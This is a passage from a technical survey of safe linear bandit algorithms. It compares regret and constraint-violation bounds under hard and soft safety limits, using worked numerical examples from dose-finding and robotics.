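The regret comparison is limited because the regret bounds do not cover the small perturbations it used. The proof for S-COLTS uses random perturbation vectors of length √(3d), or about 5.2 in this problem, while the simulations used length 0.5 for both algorithms. Gangrade and Saligrama chose this length after trial runs on the same problem, in which it still led to optimistic choices almost all the time. The safety guarantee holds for perturbations of any size, because the learner always checks its final action against the certified set.

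### Comparison of the algorithms

The regret rates in the table omit logarithmic factors. For Safe-LUCB, the table gives only the dependence on T, because the dependence on d varies with the shape of the initial safe set.

| Algorithm | Actions and prior knowledge | How the learner gets cost information | Regret | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB, positive slack | Convex set around zero; slack or a lower bound on it known | Infers it from losses through B | √T | Hard in general; 2d convex problems with the larger confidence set |
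| Safe-LUCB, zero or unknown slack | Convex set around zero | Infers it from losses through B | T^(2/3) | As above |
| GSLUCB | As above; tested with finitely many arms | Infers it from losses through B | T^(2/3) in the worst case | As above, plus a bound on the slack during exploration |
| Safe-LTS | Convex set containing zero | Measures it | (1 + LS/τ) · d^(3/2)√T | One convex problem with a curved constraint per limit |
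| LC-LUCB | Star-convex sets, which may change; x₀ with known reward and cost | Measures it | (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · d√T | Hard in general; easy for finitely many segments |
| S-COLTS | Convex set; x₀, whose cost may be unknown | Measures it | (1 + g/(τ − c₀)) · d^(3/2)√T | One linear program if linear inequalities define the action set |

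## How much reward safety costs

The regret bounds in the previous section are guarantees for particular algorithms, so a large bound could reflect a poor algorithm or a loose proof. A lower bound applies to every learner that respects the limit, so it measures the difficulty of the problem itself.

### What every safe learner must lose

For the problem with measured costs, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that no safe algorithm can do well on all instances. Whatever the algorithm, there are reward and cost parameters for which its regret is at least

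max( d√T / (8e²), (1 − r₀) / (21(τ − c₀)²) ),

where e is about 2.718 and mean rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. The number of rounds T must be at least 168e/(1 − r₀) times this value.

The first term is the reward lost while learning in d dimensions, which a learner without a safety limit also loses. The second term comes from the safety limit. It does not grow with T, but it quadruples when the margin halves.

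The second term arises because a small margin τ − c₀ keeps safe experiments close to x₀. Suppose the actions form a line segment from x₀ to an action x with mean reward 1, and the cost of x is either 1 or just below τ. For any mixture of x₀ and x that is safe in both cases, the mean cost differs between the cases by less than τ − c₀. With noise of a fixed size, the learner therefore needs on the order of 1/(τ − c₀)² rounds near x₀ to tell the cases apart, and it loses almost 1 − r₀ in each round.

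With d = 5, T = 1,000,000, r₀ = 0.6 and a margin of 0.005, the first term is about 85 and the second about 762, so the safety limit accounts for most of the bound. The theorem applies because T exceeds the required 870,000 or so rounds. If the best safe action had reward 1, playing x₀ for about 1,900 rounds would produce a regret of 762. With a margin of 0.05, the second term would be only 7.6, and the safety limit would add little to the bound.

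Only the first term grows with T, so it eventually equals the second. With a margin of 0.005, this takes about 81 million rounds.

Shi and colleagues prove a similar bound for safe reinforcement learning, where each episode has H steps. Their safety term is H/24 divided by the square of a margin.

### When the margin is too thin for the run

If the margin is of order 1/√T, the learner needs on the order of T rounds, the length of the whole run, to find out whether it can leave x₀. The lower bound is proportional to T, so the average loss per round does not shrink as T grows. Pacchiano and colleagues describe learning with such a small margin as impossible in the worst case.

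The constant is small, though. At the smallest margin the theorem covers, about 4.7/√T, it guarantees a regret of at least (1 − r₀)T/457. For r₀ = 0.6 and a million rounds, that is about 876, compared with a loss of up to 400,000 from always playing x₀. The theorem therefore proves that the average loss per round cannot vanish, though it could still be small.

Regret can grow faster with the number of rounds T if the safety margin τ − c₀ shrinks as T increases. If 1/(τ − c₀) equals √d · T^(3/8) and r₀ is at most 1/2, the regret is at least of order d · T^(3/4), whereas an unconstrained learner can achieve regret of order d√T.

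### Does the margin add to the regret or multiply it?

The upper bound for LC-LUCB depends on d and T in the same way as the first term of the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. But the inverse margin multiplies d√T in the upper bound and appears only in a separate term of the lower bound.

This gap can be very large. In the example above, with R = 0.1, L = λ = S = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound for LC-LUCB is about 3.7 million. A learner that always plays x₀ can't lose more than 400,000, so the bound is uninformative here. It takes about 130 million rounds for the bound to become smaller than the loss from always playing x₀. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the squared margin in their lower bound is optimal.

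Later work on lotteries over separate arms suggests that the multiplication is real. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) proves a lower bound with a term of order

g√T / ρ,

where g is again the reward advantage of the best safe choice over the known safe one, and ρ is the largest margin that any policy can attain. The construction contains only one strictly safe strategy, so the learner has no safer place from which to explore.

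This result also applies to safe linear bandits. We can treat the arm probabilities as an action vector, draw an arm, and show the learner the reward and cost without revealing which arm produced them. The learner then faces a linear bandit with bounded noise and a limit on the mean cost. Any linear algorithm that beat the bound in this setting would also beat it on the original problem with separate arms.

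So an inverse margin must multiply √T in the worst case, but it need not be the margin of the known safe action. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, separate the two margins. They study reinforcement learning with losses that can change arbitrarily between episodes, and their limit applies to a policy's expected cost. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a larger margin, without breaking the limit, and then uses it as the new baseline. Its regret is of order

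√T/ρ + 1/((τ − c₀)ρ),

up to logarithmic factors and other problem constants, where τ − c₀ is the margin of the policy known at the start. They prove a matching lower bound for the dependence on T and both margins.

Suppose the initial margin is 0.005, the largest attainable margin is 0.2, and T is a million. Ignoring constants, an algorithm that keeps its original baseline has a bound of √T/0.005 = 200,000. The bound for MA-OPS is 5,000 + 1,000 = 6,000.

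A rough calculation explains the length of the search. The learner needs about 1/ρ² plays of an arm to tell whether its cost is ρ below the limit or ρ above it. Until it knows, it can play the arm with a probability of only about (τ − c₀)/ρ in each round. Collecting enough plays therefore takes about 1/((τ − c₀)ρ) rounds, or 1,000 in the example.

Mixing actions reveals an unknown arm's cost more slowly than choosing one action at random each round. Random choice occasionally plays the unknown arm in full, which gives a full-strength observation. A mixture plays only a small share of it every round, which shrinks the signal but not the noise. The two possible mean costs of the mixture differ by only about 2(τ − c₀), so the learner needs on the order of 1/(τ − c₀)² rounds to tell them apart, or 40,000 in the example. A limit on the mean cost of each action rules out this random choice, so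 the slower search accounts for part of the reward lost under the stricter guarantee.

In the running example, the zero action has a margin of 0.11, while the corner (−1, −1) has a cost of −0.86 and so a margin of 0.97. The corner has a poor reward, but its larger margin would make it a much better base for safe experiments.

### Corners, smooth boundaries and cusps

The shape of the safe set also affects how much reward is lost. A learner that knows an action's effect only to within some error must stay that far from the boundary, and in a narrow corner this margin keeps the learner far from the tip.

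Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) made this idea precise in *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*. In their model, each action produces a vector of responses equal to an unknown linear function of the action plus noise. The mean response must stay in a known safety set. The reward is a known function of that response, and this function can be nonlinear but must not change too abruptly.

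Shrinking the set of feasible responses by a distance s keeps only the points whose surrounding ball of radius s lies entirely in the set. The sharpness of the set at s is the largest distance from any point in the original set to the nearest remaining point. The table gives the sharpness of several shapes in the plane at s = 0.01.

| Shape | Distance from the worst point to the shrunken set |
|---|---|
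| Disc | 0.010 |
| Corner with a right angle | 0.014 |
| Corner with an angle of 20 degrees | 0.058 |
| Cusp between the curves y = x² and y = −x² | about 0.10 |
| Disc with a thin line sticking out | at least the length of the line |

If the best response is at the edge of a disc, the learner has to move back by 0.01. If it is at the tip of a 20-degree corner, the learner has to move back almost six times as far, because it must stay 0.01 away from both walls.

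For both shapes, the distance is proportional to s, so we can write it as k · s. Their algorithm has the same two phases as Safe-LUCB and faces the same trade-off. After T′ rounds of exploration, s is of order 1/√T′, and the main part of the regret is about

T′ + kT/√T′,

which again leads to a rate of T^(2/3). A sharp corner increases the constant k but does not change the rate. Hutchinson and colleagues prove that this holds for every compact convex set with a non-empty interior, and for some non-convex sets.

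The bound is worse for the cusp. Its sharpness is about √s, so the second term becomes T/(T′)^(1/4), and the best choice of T′ gives a bound of order T^(4/5). On the thin line, the learner can never be certain of staying in the set, and the bound grows in proportion to T.

The researchers simulated three polytopes in three dimensions, with six runs for each. This small experiment gave some evidence that sharper sets lead to higher regret.

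The T^(2/3) rate in this model also holds for a disc, so corners are not its only cause. When the reward is linear, a different algorithm achieves a √T rate for any convex safety set that contains a ball around zero.

### Choosing a direction first

*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) presents ROFUL, short for Restrained Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty for Linear bandits. The algorithm uses the fact that if the zero action is safe and the best reward is positive, the best action is always the longest safe action in its direction, since a longer one would earn more reward. The learner therefore has to find the best direction and then how far it can safely go in that direction.

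With a linear limit and measured costs, ROFUL works as follows in each round.

1. It computes the certified safe set and also an optimistic set, which contains every action whose lowest plausible cost is within the limit.
2. It finds the action in the optimistic set with the highest optimistic reward.
3. It scales that action towards zero until the result is certified as safe, and plays it.

When the confidence sets are correct, the optimistic set contains x⋆, so the action in step 2 looks at least as good as x⋆ really is. The learner no longer penalises actions with uncertain costs when it chooses a direction. Scaling reduces the reward by an amount proportional to the width w_t of the action played. These widths add up to order √T, so the regret is of order d√T/τ, up to logarithmic factors. S-COLTS later combined the same kind of scaling with random perturbations.

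This rate matches that of inflated UCB rules such as LC-LUCB. The advantage of ROFUL is that its degree of caution depends on the data, whereas an inflated rule has to fix its extra optimism in advance from worst-case values. Let S_θ and S_μ be the known bounds on the lengths of θ and μ. If actions have length at most 1, ROFUL has the smaller regret bound when

S_θ − ‖θ‖ > S_μ − τ,

that is, when the assumed bound on the reward parameter is loose and the safety limit is not very strict. In the running example, the limit is strict and the inequality fails.

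The simulations showed the same pattern. Over 30 random problems with limits between 0.25 and 1, ROFUL had lower average regret than an inflated UCB rule. With limits between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar, and the inflated rule's regret varied less.

Thinking in directions also leads to better bounds in two special cases. In a well-separated instance, the best safe action beats every safe action in any other direction by at least some gap G > 0. In the earlier example with two drugs, G is 0.2. ROFUL then chooses a wrong direction at most on the order of

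d² log²T / (τ²G²)

times. If the learner knows G, it can tell when it has identified the right direction, restart, and learn only how far to go. The total regret is of order d²/(τ²G) + √T/τ, up to logarithmic factors, so for long runs the main term no longer depends on the dimension.

This requires very long runs and a suitable action set. For the two drugs, with R = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a bound of 1.1 on both parameters, the theorem allows about 2.3 million wrong choices in ten million rounds. In the running example's square, G is zero because directions next to the best one give almost as much reward.

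The other special case is a finite star-convex set, which consists of k line segments from zero. Safe Phased Elimination (Safe-PE) works in phases of doubling length. In each phase it plays the actions it is least certain about, then discards directions with low estimated rewards and extends the remaining segments as far as it can certify as safe. Its regret is of order √(dT)/τ², and k affects only logarithmic factors. With ten drugs that cannot be combined, √(dT) is smaller than d√T by a factor of about 3.2. However, the bound contains 1/τ² instead of 1/τ, so it improves on ROFUL's only if τ is larger than about 0.3, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a simulation with ten such segments, ROFUL had lower regret than Safe-PE, even though its bound grows faster with d.

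Neither improvement removes the √T growth in regret. Without a safety limit, a large gap between the best action and its alternatives can reduce regret to a power of log T. When the limit is unknown, a learner that must stay safe can no longer achieve this. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2024) proves that on some instances with large gaps, every method incurs regret or safety violations of order √T, because no method can locate the best action exactly.

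In the running example, each unit of cost that the learner leaves unused near the optimum loses 0.9/0.55, or about 1.64, units of reward. Suppose the learner knows the right edge of the square and measures costs with a noise level of 0.1. If it stays three standard errors below the limit, it loses about 0.49/√t units of reward in round t. This adds up to about 980 units over a million rounds, even though only the exact position of the limit is still unknown.

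### Is T^(2/3) ever necessary?

Amani and colleagues left open whether anyone could improve their rate of T^(2/3) for zero slack. The answer depends on what the learner observes.

If the reward is linear and the learner measures the quantity that the safety limit constrains, regret grows as √T over T rounds. Safe-LTS, LC-LUCB and ROFUL all achieve this rate, and no algorithm can do better in general. The rate is the same whether the best safe action is inside the limit or exactly on it, because playing close to the limit gives the learner the data it needs to get closer.

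Rates have also improved in online convex optimisation, a related field in which the learner faces convex losses that may change from round to round. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) cites a rate of T^(2/3) for a version with unknown linear safety constraints. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2025) reduced this to √T without any violations, so the slower rate was a weakness of the earlier method.

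In the known-matrix model of Amani and colleagues, the rate is √T if the learner knows a positive lower bound on the slack, or if the action set is convex and B is the identity. For other matrices with zero slack, the best known rate is T^(2/3). No matching lower bound appears to have been published, so whether this rate can be improved remains open.

However, a short argument suggests that T^(2/3) is the true rate. Let the actions fill the square [−1, 1]², let B swap the two coordinates, and let the unknown loss vector be m = (−0.6, 0.3) with a limit of 0.15. The best safe action is (1, 0.25), which is exactly on the limit. Playing it gives the learner information about m₁ + 0.25m₂, but the limit applies to 0.25m₁ + m₂, so the learner cannot find out whether the action is safe by repeating it.

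Playing the best action leaves one combination of the cost parameters unknown, so the learner has to play other actions to estimate it. The best action is a corner of the safe set, so any other safe action at distance r from it loses reward at least in proportion to r. Playing that action adds information about the unknown combination at most in proportion to r². Since r is bounded, the total information is at most a constant times the regret.

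Suppose the learner wants to know the cost to within ε. It needs information of order 1/ε², which costs regret of the same order. Until it has more, it must stay about ε below the limit and lose an amount proportional to ε in every round. The total is of order

1/ε² + εT,

which is smallest when ε is of order T^(−1/3). The regret is then of order T^(2/3). This is the same trade-off as in Safe-LUCB, but here it applies to any safe learner. The argument fails when B is the identity or when the learner measures costs, because playing the best action then reveals its own cost.

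Partial monitoring, a general theory of learning from indirect feedback, contains a proven version of this distinction. In some problems, the learner incurs a constant amount of regret in each round in which it gathers the information it needs (*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making*, 2023). *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) shows that regret in such finite problems grows at best as T^(2/3), but as √T when nearly optimal actions provide enough information. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) gives the same lower rates when losses need not follow a fixed distribution. These theorems do not include a safety limit, so they support the argument only by analogy.

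| Problem | Best known rate in T | Can it be improved? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward, measured costs | √T | No |
| Changing convex losses, unknown linear limits | √T, previously T^(2/3) | No |
| Non-linear reward of a measured response | T^(2/3) | Unknown |
| Costs inferred through B, known positive slack | √T | No |
| Costs inferred through B, zero slack, B the identity, convex actions | √T | No |
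| Costs inferred through B, zero slack, other matrices | T^(2/3) | Probably not in general, but no published proof |

### Limits that remain with a quantum computer

Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026), in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*, show that even a learner with a quantum computer has worst-case regret of at least order (d − 1)√T if the feedback is classical, meaning that each round returns one ordinary noisy measurement. This holds even if no action breaks a limit. The bound comes from the limited information in the data, which faster processing cannot increase.

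The rate does improve if the learner has coherent access, which means it can run the process that generates the feedback as a reversible quantum circuit. This might be possible for a simulation, but not for a patient. Regret then grows only like a power of log T. But the margin still matters. With two dimensions and a single limit, there are instances on which any learner that must stay safe with probability at least 3/4 has regret of order

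g · min(T, 1/(τ − c₀))

with probability at least 1/2, even if it knows the margin exactly.

Zhang and colleagues list a regret term of order d²g/(τ − c₀)² for S-COLTS, the classical counterpart. Coherent access can reduce the dependence on the margin τ − c₀ from inverse-square to inverse, because it estimates a mean to accuracy ε with about 1/ε queries instead of 1/ε² samples. For a margin of 0.005, that is 200 queries instead of 40,000 samples, ignoring constants. The learner must still make those queries near the known safe action, because it cannot determine whether moving further away is safe until it has made them.

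## Learning faster by tolerating small violations

The algorithms described so far forbid every violation, and their learners give up reward for this, especially when the known safe action has a small margin. This approach is called hard enforcement. Soft enforcement also judges each round separately, but it adds up the excesses instead of forbidding them. A soft learner tries to keep two totals small:

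regret = Σₜ max(0, ⟨x⋆ − x_t, θ⟩),

violation = Σₜ max(0, ⟨x_t, μ⟩ − τ).

The violation is the sum of the amounts by which unsafe rounds exceed the limit, as in the earlier comparison with budgets, so a safe round never cancels an unsafe one. Regret must also ignore negative terms, because an unsafe action can earn more than x⋆, and that gain would otherwise offset losses in other rounds. With several limits, only the largest excess in each round counts.

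A soft learner does not need a known safe action, because it does not have to respect the limit in the first round, before it has any data. If its first action is unsafe, the excess only adds to a total, and the learner can learn from the result. It succeeds if its total loss and its total excess over the limit both grow more slowly than T, so that the average of each shrinks towards zero.

### Separate arms: logarithmic regret and few unsafe plays

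Soft enforcement makes the biggest difference for unrelated arms, where a learner under a hard limit may never find out that a better arm is safe. In Chen and colleagues' simple rule for this case, the learner tries each arm once, then does the following in each round.

1. It computes an upper bound on each arm's mean reward and a lower bound on its mean cost.
2. It excludes every arm whose lower bound on cost is above the limit.
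3. It plays the remaining arm with the highest upper bound on reward.

The rule is doubly optimistic, since it gives each arm the benefit of the doubt on both reward and cost. An unsafe arm stays available until the data show that it is unsafe, which takes on the order of log T plays. If an arm is both unsafe and inferior, the learner drops it as soon as either fault is clear. The expected number of plays of arm k is at most about

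log T / max(kl(p_k, p⋆), kl(q_k, τ)),

where each term counts under the same conditions as in the earlier lower bound. That bound has the sum of the two terms in place of the larger one, so the rule is within a factor of two of the best possible.

Chen and colleagues simulated the rule with response and infection rates from a trial of a drug for rheumatoid arthritis.

| Dose | Response rate | Infection rate |
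|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| 25 mg | 0.340 | 0.259 |
| 75 mg | 0.469 | 0.184 |
| 150 mg | 0.465 | 0.209 |
| 300 mg | 0.537 | 0.293 |

With a limit of 0.21 on the infection rate, 75 mg is the best safe dose, and 25 mg and 300 mg are unsafe. The main term of the theoretical bound allows about 880 unsafe plays in 50,000 rounds, and the number of unsafe plays in simulations stayed well below the bound. But if the limit were 0.20, 150 mg would also be unsafe, by only 0.009. Chen and colleagues expected the learner to need 100,000 rounds before it gave this dose less than about a third of the time. Around 33,000 such plays would add only about 300 to the total excess over the limit.

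Thompson sampling works for rewards, but its simplest version fails for costs. If the best safe arm is exactly at the limit, a randomly drawn cost exceeds the limit about half the time, however much data the learner has, so the learner keeps rejecting the best arm. Using a low quantile of the cost distribution instead of a random draw solves this problem, and that version performed best in the simulations.

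### DOSS: the same idea for linear costs

Aditya Gangrade, Tianrui Chen and Venkatesh Saligrama extended double optimism to linear bandits in *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*. Their algorithm is DOSS, short for Doubly-Optimistic Safe Selection. In each round, it considers all actions that could be safe according to the data,

{ x : ⟨x, μ̂_t⟩ − β_t w_t(x) ≤ τ },

and plays the one with the highest optimistic reward, ⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ + β_t w_t(x). The certified safe set has a plus sign where this set has a minus. ROFUL chooses its direction in the same way, but then scales the action back until it is certified as safe.

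When the confidence sets are correct, this larger set always contains x⋆, so the usual optimism argument works again and the loss in round t is at most 2β_t w_t(x_t). The excess has the same bound, because the true cost of x_t is at most 2β_t w_t(x_t) above its lowest plausible cost. The total loss and total excess are therefore both of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, and neither bound depends on the margin of any safe action.

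The early violations can be large, though. In the running example, every action in the square could be safe under the initial bound ‖μ‖ ≤ 1, so DOSS starts at one of the corners, like ordinary linear UCB. If it picks (1, 1), the cost is 0.86, which exceeds the limit of 0.11 by 0.75.

### Why regret and violations cannot both be very small

A one-dimensional example shows why regret or violations must grow like √T on some problems. The learner chooses x between 0 and 1, the reward is x, and the cost is ax, with a limit of 0.25. Suppose a is either 0.495 or 0.505, so the best safe action is about 0.505 or 0.495, respectively. With noise of standard deviation 1, the learner needs tens of thousands of rounds to tell these cases apart.

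Until then, playing above the midpoint exceeds the limit by at least 0.0025 per round if a is 0.505, and playing below it loses at least 0.005 in reward per round if a is 0.495. Over 10,000 rounds, this adds up to a violation of about 25 for a learner that always plays above the midpoint, or a regret of about 50 for one that always plays below it.

Hard methods avoid violations but have regret of order √T, while DOSS can have very low regret but violations of order √T. A related difficulty arises even when the learner only wants to identify the best safe policy. Das, Azize and Basu show in *Safely Optimal* that identifying it exactly is statistically unstable.

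### Counting which constraints are active

DOSS achieves regret of order log²T when linear inequalities define the safe set, making it a polytope. An optimistic learner that knew this polytope would always play a corner. There are finitely many corners, so each wrong one earns less than the best by at least some fixed amount, and the learner stops playing it once the error bound is small enough. This argument fails when the limit is unknown, because the estimated corners move whenever the estimate of μ changes.

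But the list of constraints does not change. In d dimensions, a corner is where d constraints meet, and there are only finitely many ways to choose d constraints from the list. DOSS always plays a corner of some polytope consistent with its data, so we can count how often it chooses the wrong constraints.

Suppose the reward is x₁ + 2x₂. The learner knows the constraints x₂ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ x₁ and x₁ ≤ 1, but has to learn the limit x₂ ≤ 0.5. The best safe action is (1, 0.5), where the boundaries of the unknown limit and x₁ ≤ 1 meet, and its reward is 2.

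The unknown limit also meets x₂ ≤ x₁ at (0.5, 0.5), where the reward is 1.5. If ρ is the error bound for both reward and cost, this corner could appear as far out as (0.5 + ρ, 0.5 + ρ). The true reward at that point is 1.5 + 3ρ, and the learner may overestimate it by another ρ, giving 1.5 + 4ρ. DOSS chooses this corner only if that total is at least 2, so ρ must be at least 1/8. The other wrong pairs of constraints require a larger error.

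Let Γ be the smallest error bound at which DOSS can choose wrong constraints, which is 1/8 here. DOSS chooses wrong constraints in O(d² log²T/Γ²) rounds, and the resulting regret is of order d² log²T/Γ.

In the remaining rounds, DOSS has the right constraints but places the unknown limit slightly too far out. It might play (1, 0.52), which earns 2.04 and exceeds the limit by 0.02. This adds nothing to regret, because the reward is higher than that of the best safe action. The excesses shrink roughly like 1/√t, so they add up to order √T. DOSS may therefore break the limit in most rounds, by smaller and smaller amounts. (The proof assumes that the constraints that meet at the best action are linearly independent.)

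The logarithmic bound is useful only for very long runs. In this example, ignoring constants, it becomes smaller than d√T after about 20 million rounds.

### What a total excess of √T allows

Over T = 10,000 rounds, √T is 100. A total excess of 100 could mean exceeding the limit by 0.01 in every round, or by 1 in each of 100 rounds. If the harm in each round equals the square of the excess, the first case causes 1 unit of harm in total and the second causes 100.

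The constants also matter. In the running example, with the noise and confidence settings used earlier, the bound for DOSS after 10,000 rounds is about 1,900. This allows an average excess of 0.19 per round, which is larger than the limit.

DOSS does control large excesses better than small ones. The squares of the error bounds 2β_t w_t(x_t) add up to order d² log²T, so the total squared excess also grows only at that rate. The same fact helps if an excess below some tolerance ε is harmless. An excess above ε is at most (2β_t w_t(x_t))²/ε, so the total excess in such rounds is of order

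d² log²T / ε.

DOSS doesn't need ε as an input, and the bound holds for every ε at once. However, if every violation causes the same harm regardless of size, a small total excess gives little protection.

A designer can use this result by giving DOSS a stricter limit. In the running example, if the designer lowers the limit by 0.02, DOSS can exceed it by up to 0.02 without violating the real one. The total excess over the real limit then grows only like log²T, but the best available reward falls by about 0.033 per round.

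Exact precision is also unnecessary if there are finitely many actions, or if the cost parameters can take only finitely many values, as when a drug either binds to a certain receptor or does not. Both regret and violation can then be of order log²T, although the second case requires a small change to DOSS.

Even a zero bound on the net violation, which is the running total of cost minus limit, is weaker because it does not limit the total excess. Later rounds below the limit can offset early violations. According to *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*, the pessimistic-optimistic algorithm of Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) can keep the net violation at or below zero after an initial period. This guarantee also requires the learner to know a positive margin by which some action stays below the limit.

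### E-COLTS and R-COLTS: soft limits with less computation

DOSS is hard to compute because the set of possibly safe actions is generally not convex. A simplified version solves (2d)^(m+1) convex problems per round, where d is the number of features and m is the number of unknown limits. That is 16 problems with two features and one limit, and about 3.6 trillion with nine features and nine limits.

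Gangrade and Saligrama developed two faster alternatives. Like S-COLTS, both randomly perturb the reward and cost estimates and solve the resulting problem, but they play the solution without scaling it back.

The perturbed limits might exclude every action. To prevent this, E-COLTS (Exploratory COLTS) relies on Slater's condition, which requires at least one strictly safe action, meaning one that meets every limit with room to spare. The algorithm does not need this action as an input. In some rounds, E-COLTS cycles through a fixed set of actions that point in different directions. Once it has enough data in every direction, the strictly safe action also meets the perturbed limits. The number of these exploration rounds grows roughly as √T.

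Its violation is of order √(d³T), up to logarithmic factors. For any action a with a positive margin m_a, its regret is at most of order

(1 + g_a/m_a) · √(d³T) + 1/m_a⁴,

where g_a is the reward advantage of x⋆ over a, and the last term omits factors that depend on the dimension and the action set. Since this holds for every such action, the best one determines the bound. In the running example, the factor in brackets is 5.2 for the zero action and 2.6 for the corner (−1, −1). The last term falls from about 6,800 to about 1. E-COLTS therefore benefits from the corner's large margin even though nobody has identified it in advance.

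This bound does not apply if no action has a positive margin. R-COLTS (Resampling COLTS) covers that case by drawing several perturbations per round and playing the solution with the highest perturbed reward. Each draw has a fixed chance of being optimistic, so at least one is very likely to be optimistic if the number of draws is proportional to log t. Regret and violation are then both of order √(d³T), and neither depends on a margin. With δ = 0.1, the theory requires about 85 draws in round 10,000.

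### Simulations of hard and soft methods

*Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* compares DOSS with Safe-LTS, a hard method, on the two-dimensional example with the limit x₂ ≤ 0.5. Safe-LTS started from the zero action, which has a margin of 0.5. The results are averages over 30 runs of 10,000 rounds each.

| | DOSS | Safe-LTS |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | close to 0 | over 7,000 |
| Total excess | about 800 | about 0 |

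(The main text gives a regret of 3,000 for Safe-LTS, but the appendix gives over 7,000. The higher figure fits better, because Safe-LTS stayed about 0.3 below the limit on average, and each unit of unused allowance loses at least 2 units of reward.)

Safe-LTS lost more than a third of the available reward by enforcing the limit in every round. But DOSS exceeded the limit by an average of 0.08 per round, or 16 per cent of the limit, which is not negligible. The total excess from rounds more than 0.05 over the limit almost stopped growing after about 5,000 rounds, so the first half of the run accounted for at least 550 of the overall excess of 800, or at least 0.11 per round on average. In a clinical trial, the early patients would bear most of the risk.

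This was a single problem with fairly large noise, so the size of the difference may not be typical. Safe-LTS performed well in Moradipari and colleagues' simulations.

Gangrade and Saligrama tested their soft method on the nine-dimensional problem with nine limits on which S-COLTS and Safe-LTS had no violations. They left out the exploration rounds because the zero action was always available. After 50,000 rounds, the median regret was about 600 and the total excess was roughly 3,300. The excess averaged about 0.066 per round, nearly a quarter of the 0.27 limit. Using one or two extra draws per round, as in R-COLTS, reduced regret considerably and increased violations slightly.

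### Choosing between hard and soft limits

Supporters of soft limits argue that there is often no suitable default. Suppose each dose of one drug requires a proportional dose of a second drug to control its side effects. The limit then has the form a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ ≤ 0. Giving no treatment meets this limit with zero margin, so a hard method cannot use it as a starting point. In crowdsourcing, a company pays many people to do small tasks and may not know in advance which of them meet its quality standard. The regret bounds of hard methods also do not account for the search for a safe default.

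Another argument is that many limits are less strict than they look. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) points out that engineers often build in wide safety factors and that a slightly higher dose usually has only a slightly greater effect. It adds that a limit on mean cost does not protect every individual anyway. If the limit allows a toxicity probability of 0.30, a dose with a probability of 0.31 harms, on average, one more patient in a hundred than a dose at the limit.

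These arguments are convincing for small violations, but a learner without a safe starting point may begin with a large violation. Safety factors also cover weak materials and unexpected loads, so a learner that uses up that margin leaves less protection against them. In a trial, patients who receive an unsafe dose may not benefit from what the doctors learn, and if the harm is irreversible, a later fall in the average excess does not help them.

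Soft limits suit recommendations, crowdsourcing and tests on cheap robots, where a small excess does little damage. They can also suit a power line that tolerates brief, slight overloads. A hard limit is more appropriate for brain or spinal stimulation, or for a heavy robot near people, and a safe default is usually available in these cases. Dose-finding is harder to classify. Existing designs already accept some overdosing, but a learner with a soft limit could cause serious harm if it tried the highest dose first.

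A designer can also combine the two approaches by using prior knowledge to rule out the most dangerous actions, then applying a soft limit to the rest. For example, animal tests might provide a maximum drug dose. In the running example, halving the sides of the square reduces the largest possible excess from 0.75 to 0.32. It also lowers the reward of the best safe action from 0.457 to about 0.32, so a restriction based on poor prior knowledge can lose more reward than learning under a hard limit.

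## When costs are not linear or the system changes

Every guarantee so far, hard or soft, assumes that the cost model is correct. The failure probability δ covers only unlucky noise. If the model is wrong, a learner can violate the limit in every round while passing all its own checks.

### What the safety proof assumes

The proof requires the true cost parameter μ to lie in the confidence set. This holds with the stated probability only under five assumptions. In the table, the limit on the mean cost is 0.25 and, except in the last row, actions are numbers x between 0 and 1.

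| Assumption | How it can fail | What the learner certifies |
|---|---|---|
| The cost is linear in known features | The true cost is x², but the learner fits a straight line | Large actions that look cheap because small ones were |
| The length of μ is at most S | The cost of x is x, but the learner assumes a slope of at most 0.5 | x = 0.5 in the first round, at twice the limit |
| The noise averages zero, with tails bounded by R | An action costs 500 once in 1,000 trials and otherwise nothing | An action with mean cost 0.5, because 100 trials show no harm 90 per cent of the time |
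| μ never changes | The cost of x = 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.4 after 10,000 rounds | x = 1 for about 2,300 more rounds |
| The learner receives every cost before its next choice | A treatment harms 30 of 100 patients, and 15 of those 30 drop out before reporting | A treatment that seems to harm 15 of 85 patients, or 18 per cent |

Choosing very cautious values for S and R does not always solve the problem. For the rare cost of 500, a valid R would be about 134, which would make the error bounds so wide that the learner would hardly ever leave its starting point.

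### A curved cost that looks safe

In the first row, the true cost is x² and the limit is 0.25, so actions up to 0.5 are safe. The learner assumes the cost is μx for some unknown slope μ and keeps trying x = 0.1. The mean cost there is 0.01, so the fitted line has a slope of about 0.1 and predicts a cost of 0.1 for x = 1. With R = 0.1, λ = S = 1 and δ = 0.01, the upper confidence bound on the slope falls below 0.25 after about 8,100 trials. The learner then certifies x = 1, whose true cost is 1, four times the limit. More trials at 0.1 would not correct this error, because they only narrow the interval around the same slope.

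Whether a learner makes this mistake depends on where it collects its data. A learner that always plays the largest action it can certify gets higher cost readings with each step outwards, and these make its fitted line steeper. If the readings have no noise, this learner approaches 0.5 from below and never passes it. An algorithm such as Safe-LUCB is more at risk, because it first explores a small safe set and then jumps to the best certified action.

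Adding x² as a second feature makes the model correct and the error bound valid, but someone has to think of the right feature in advance. Trials at x = 0.1 cannot separate the coefficient of x from that of x², so the error bound for x = 1 stays above 1 however often the learner repeats them.

### SafeOpt and StageOpt

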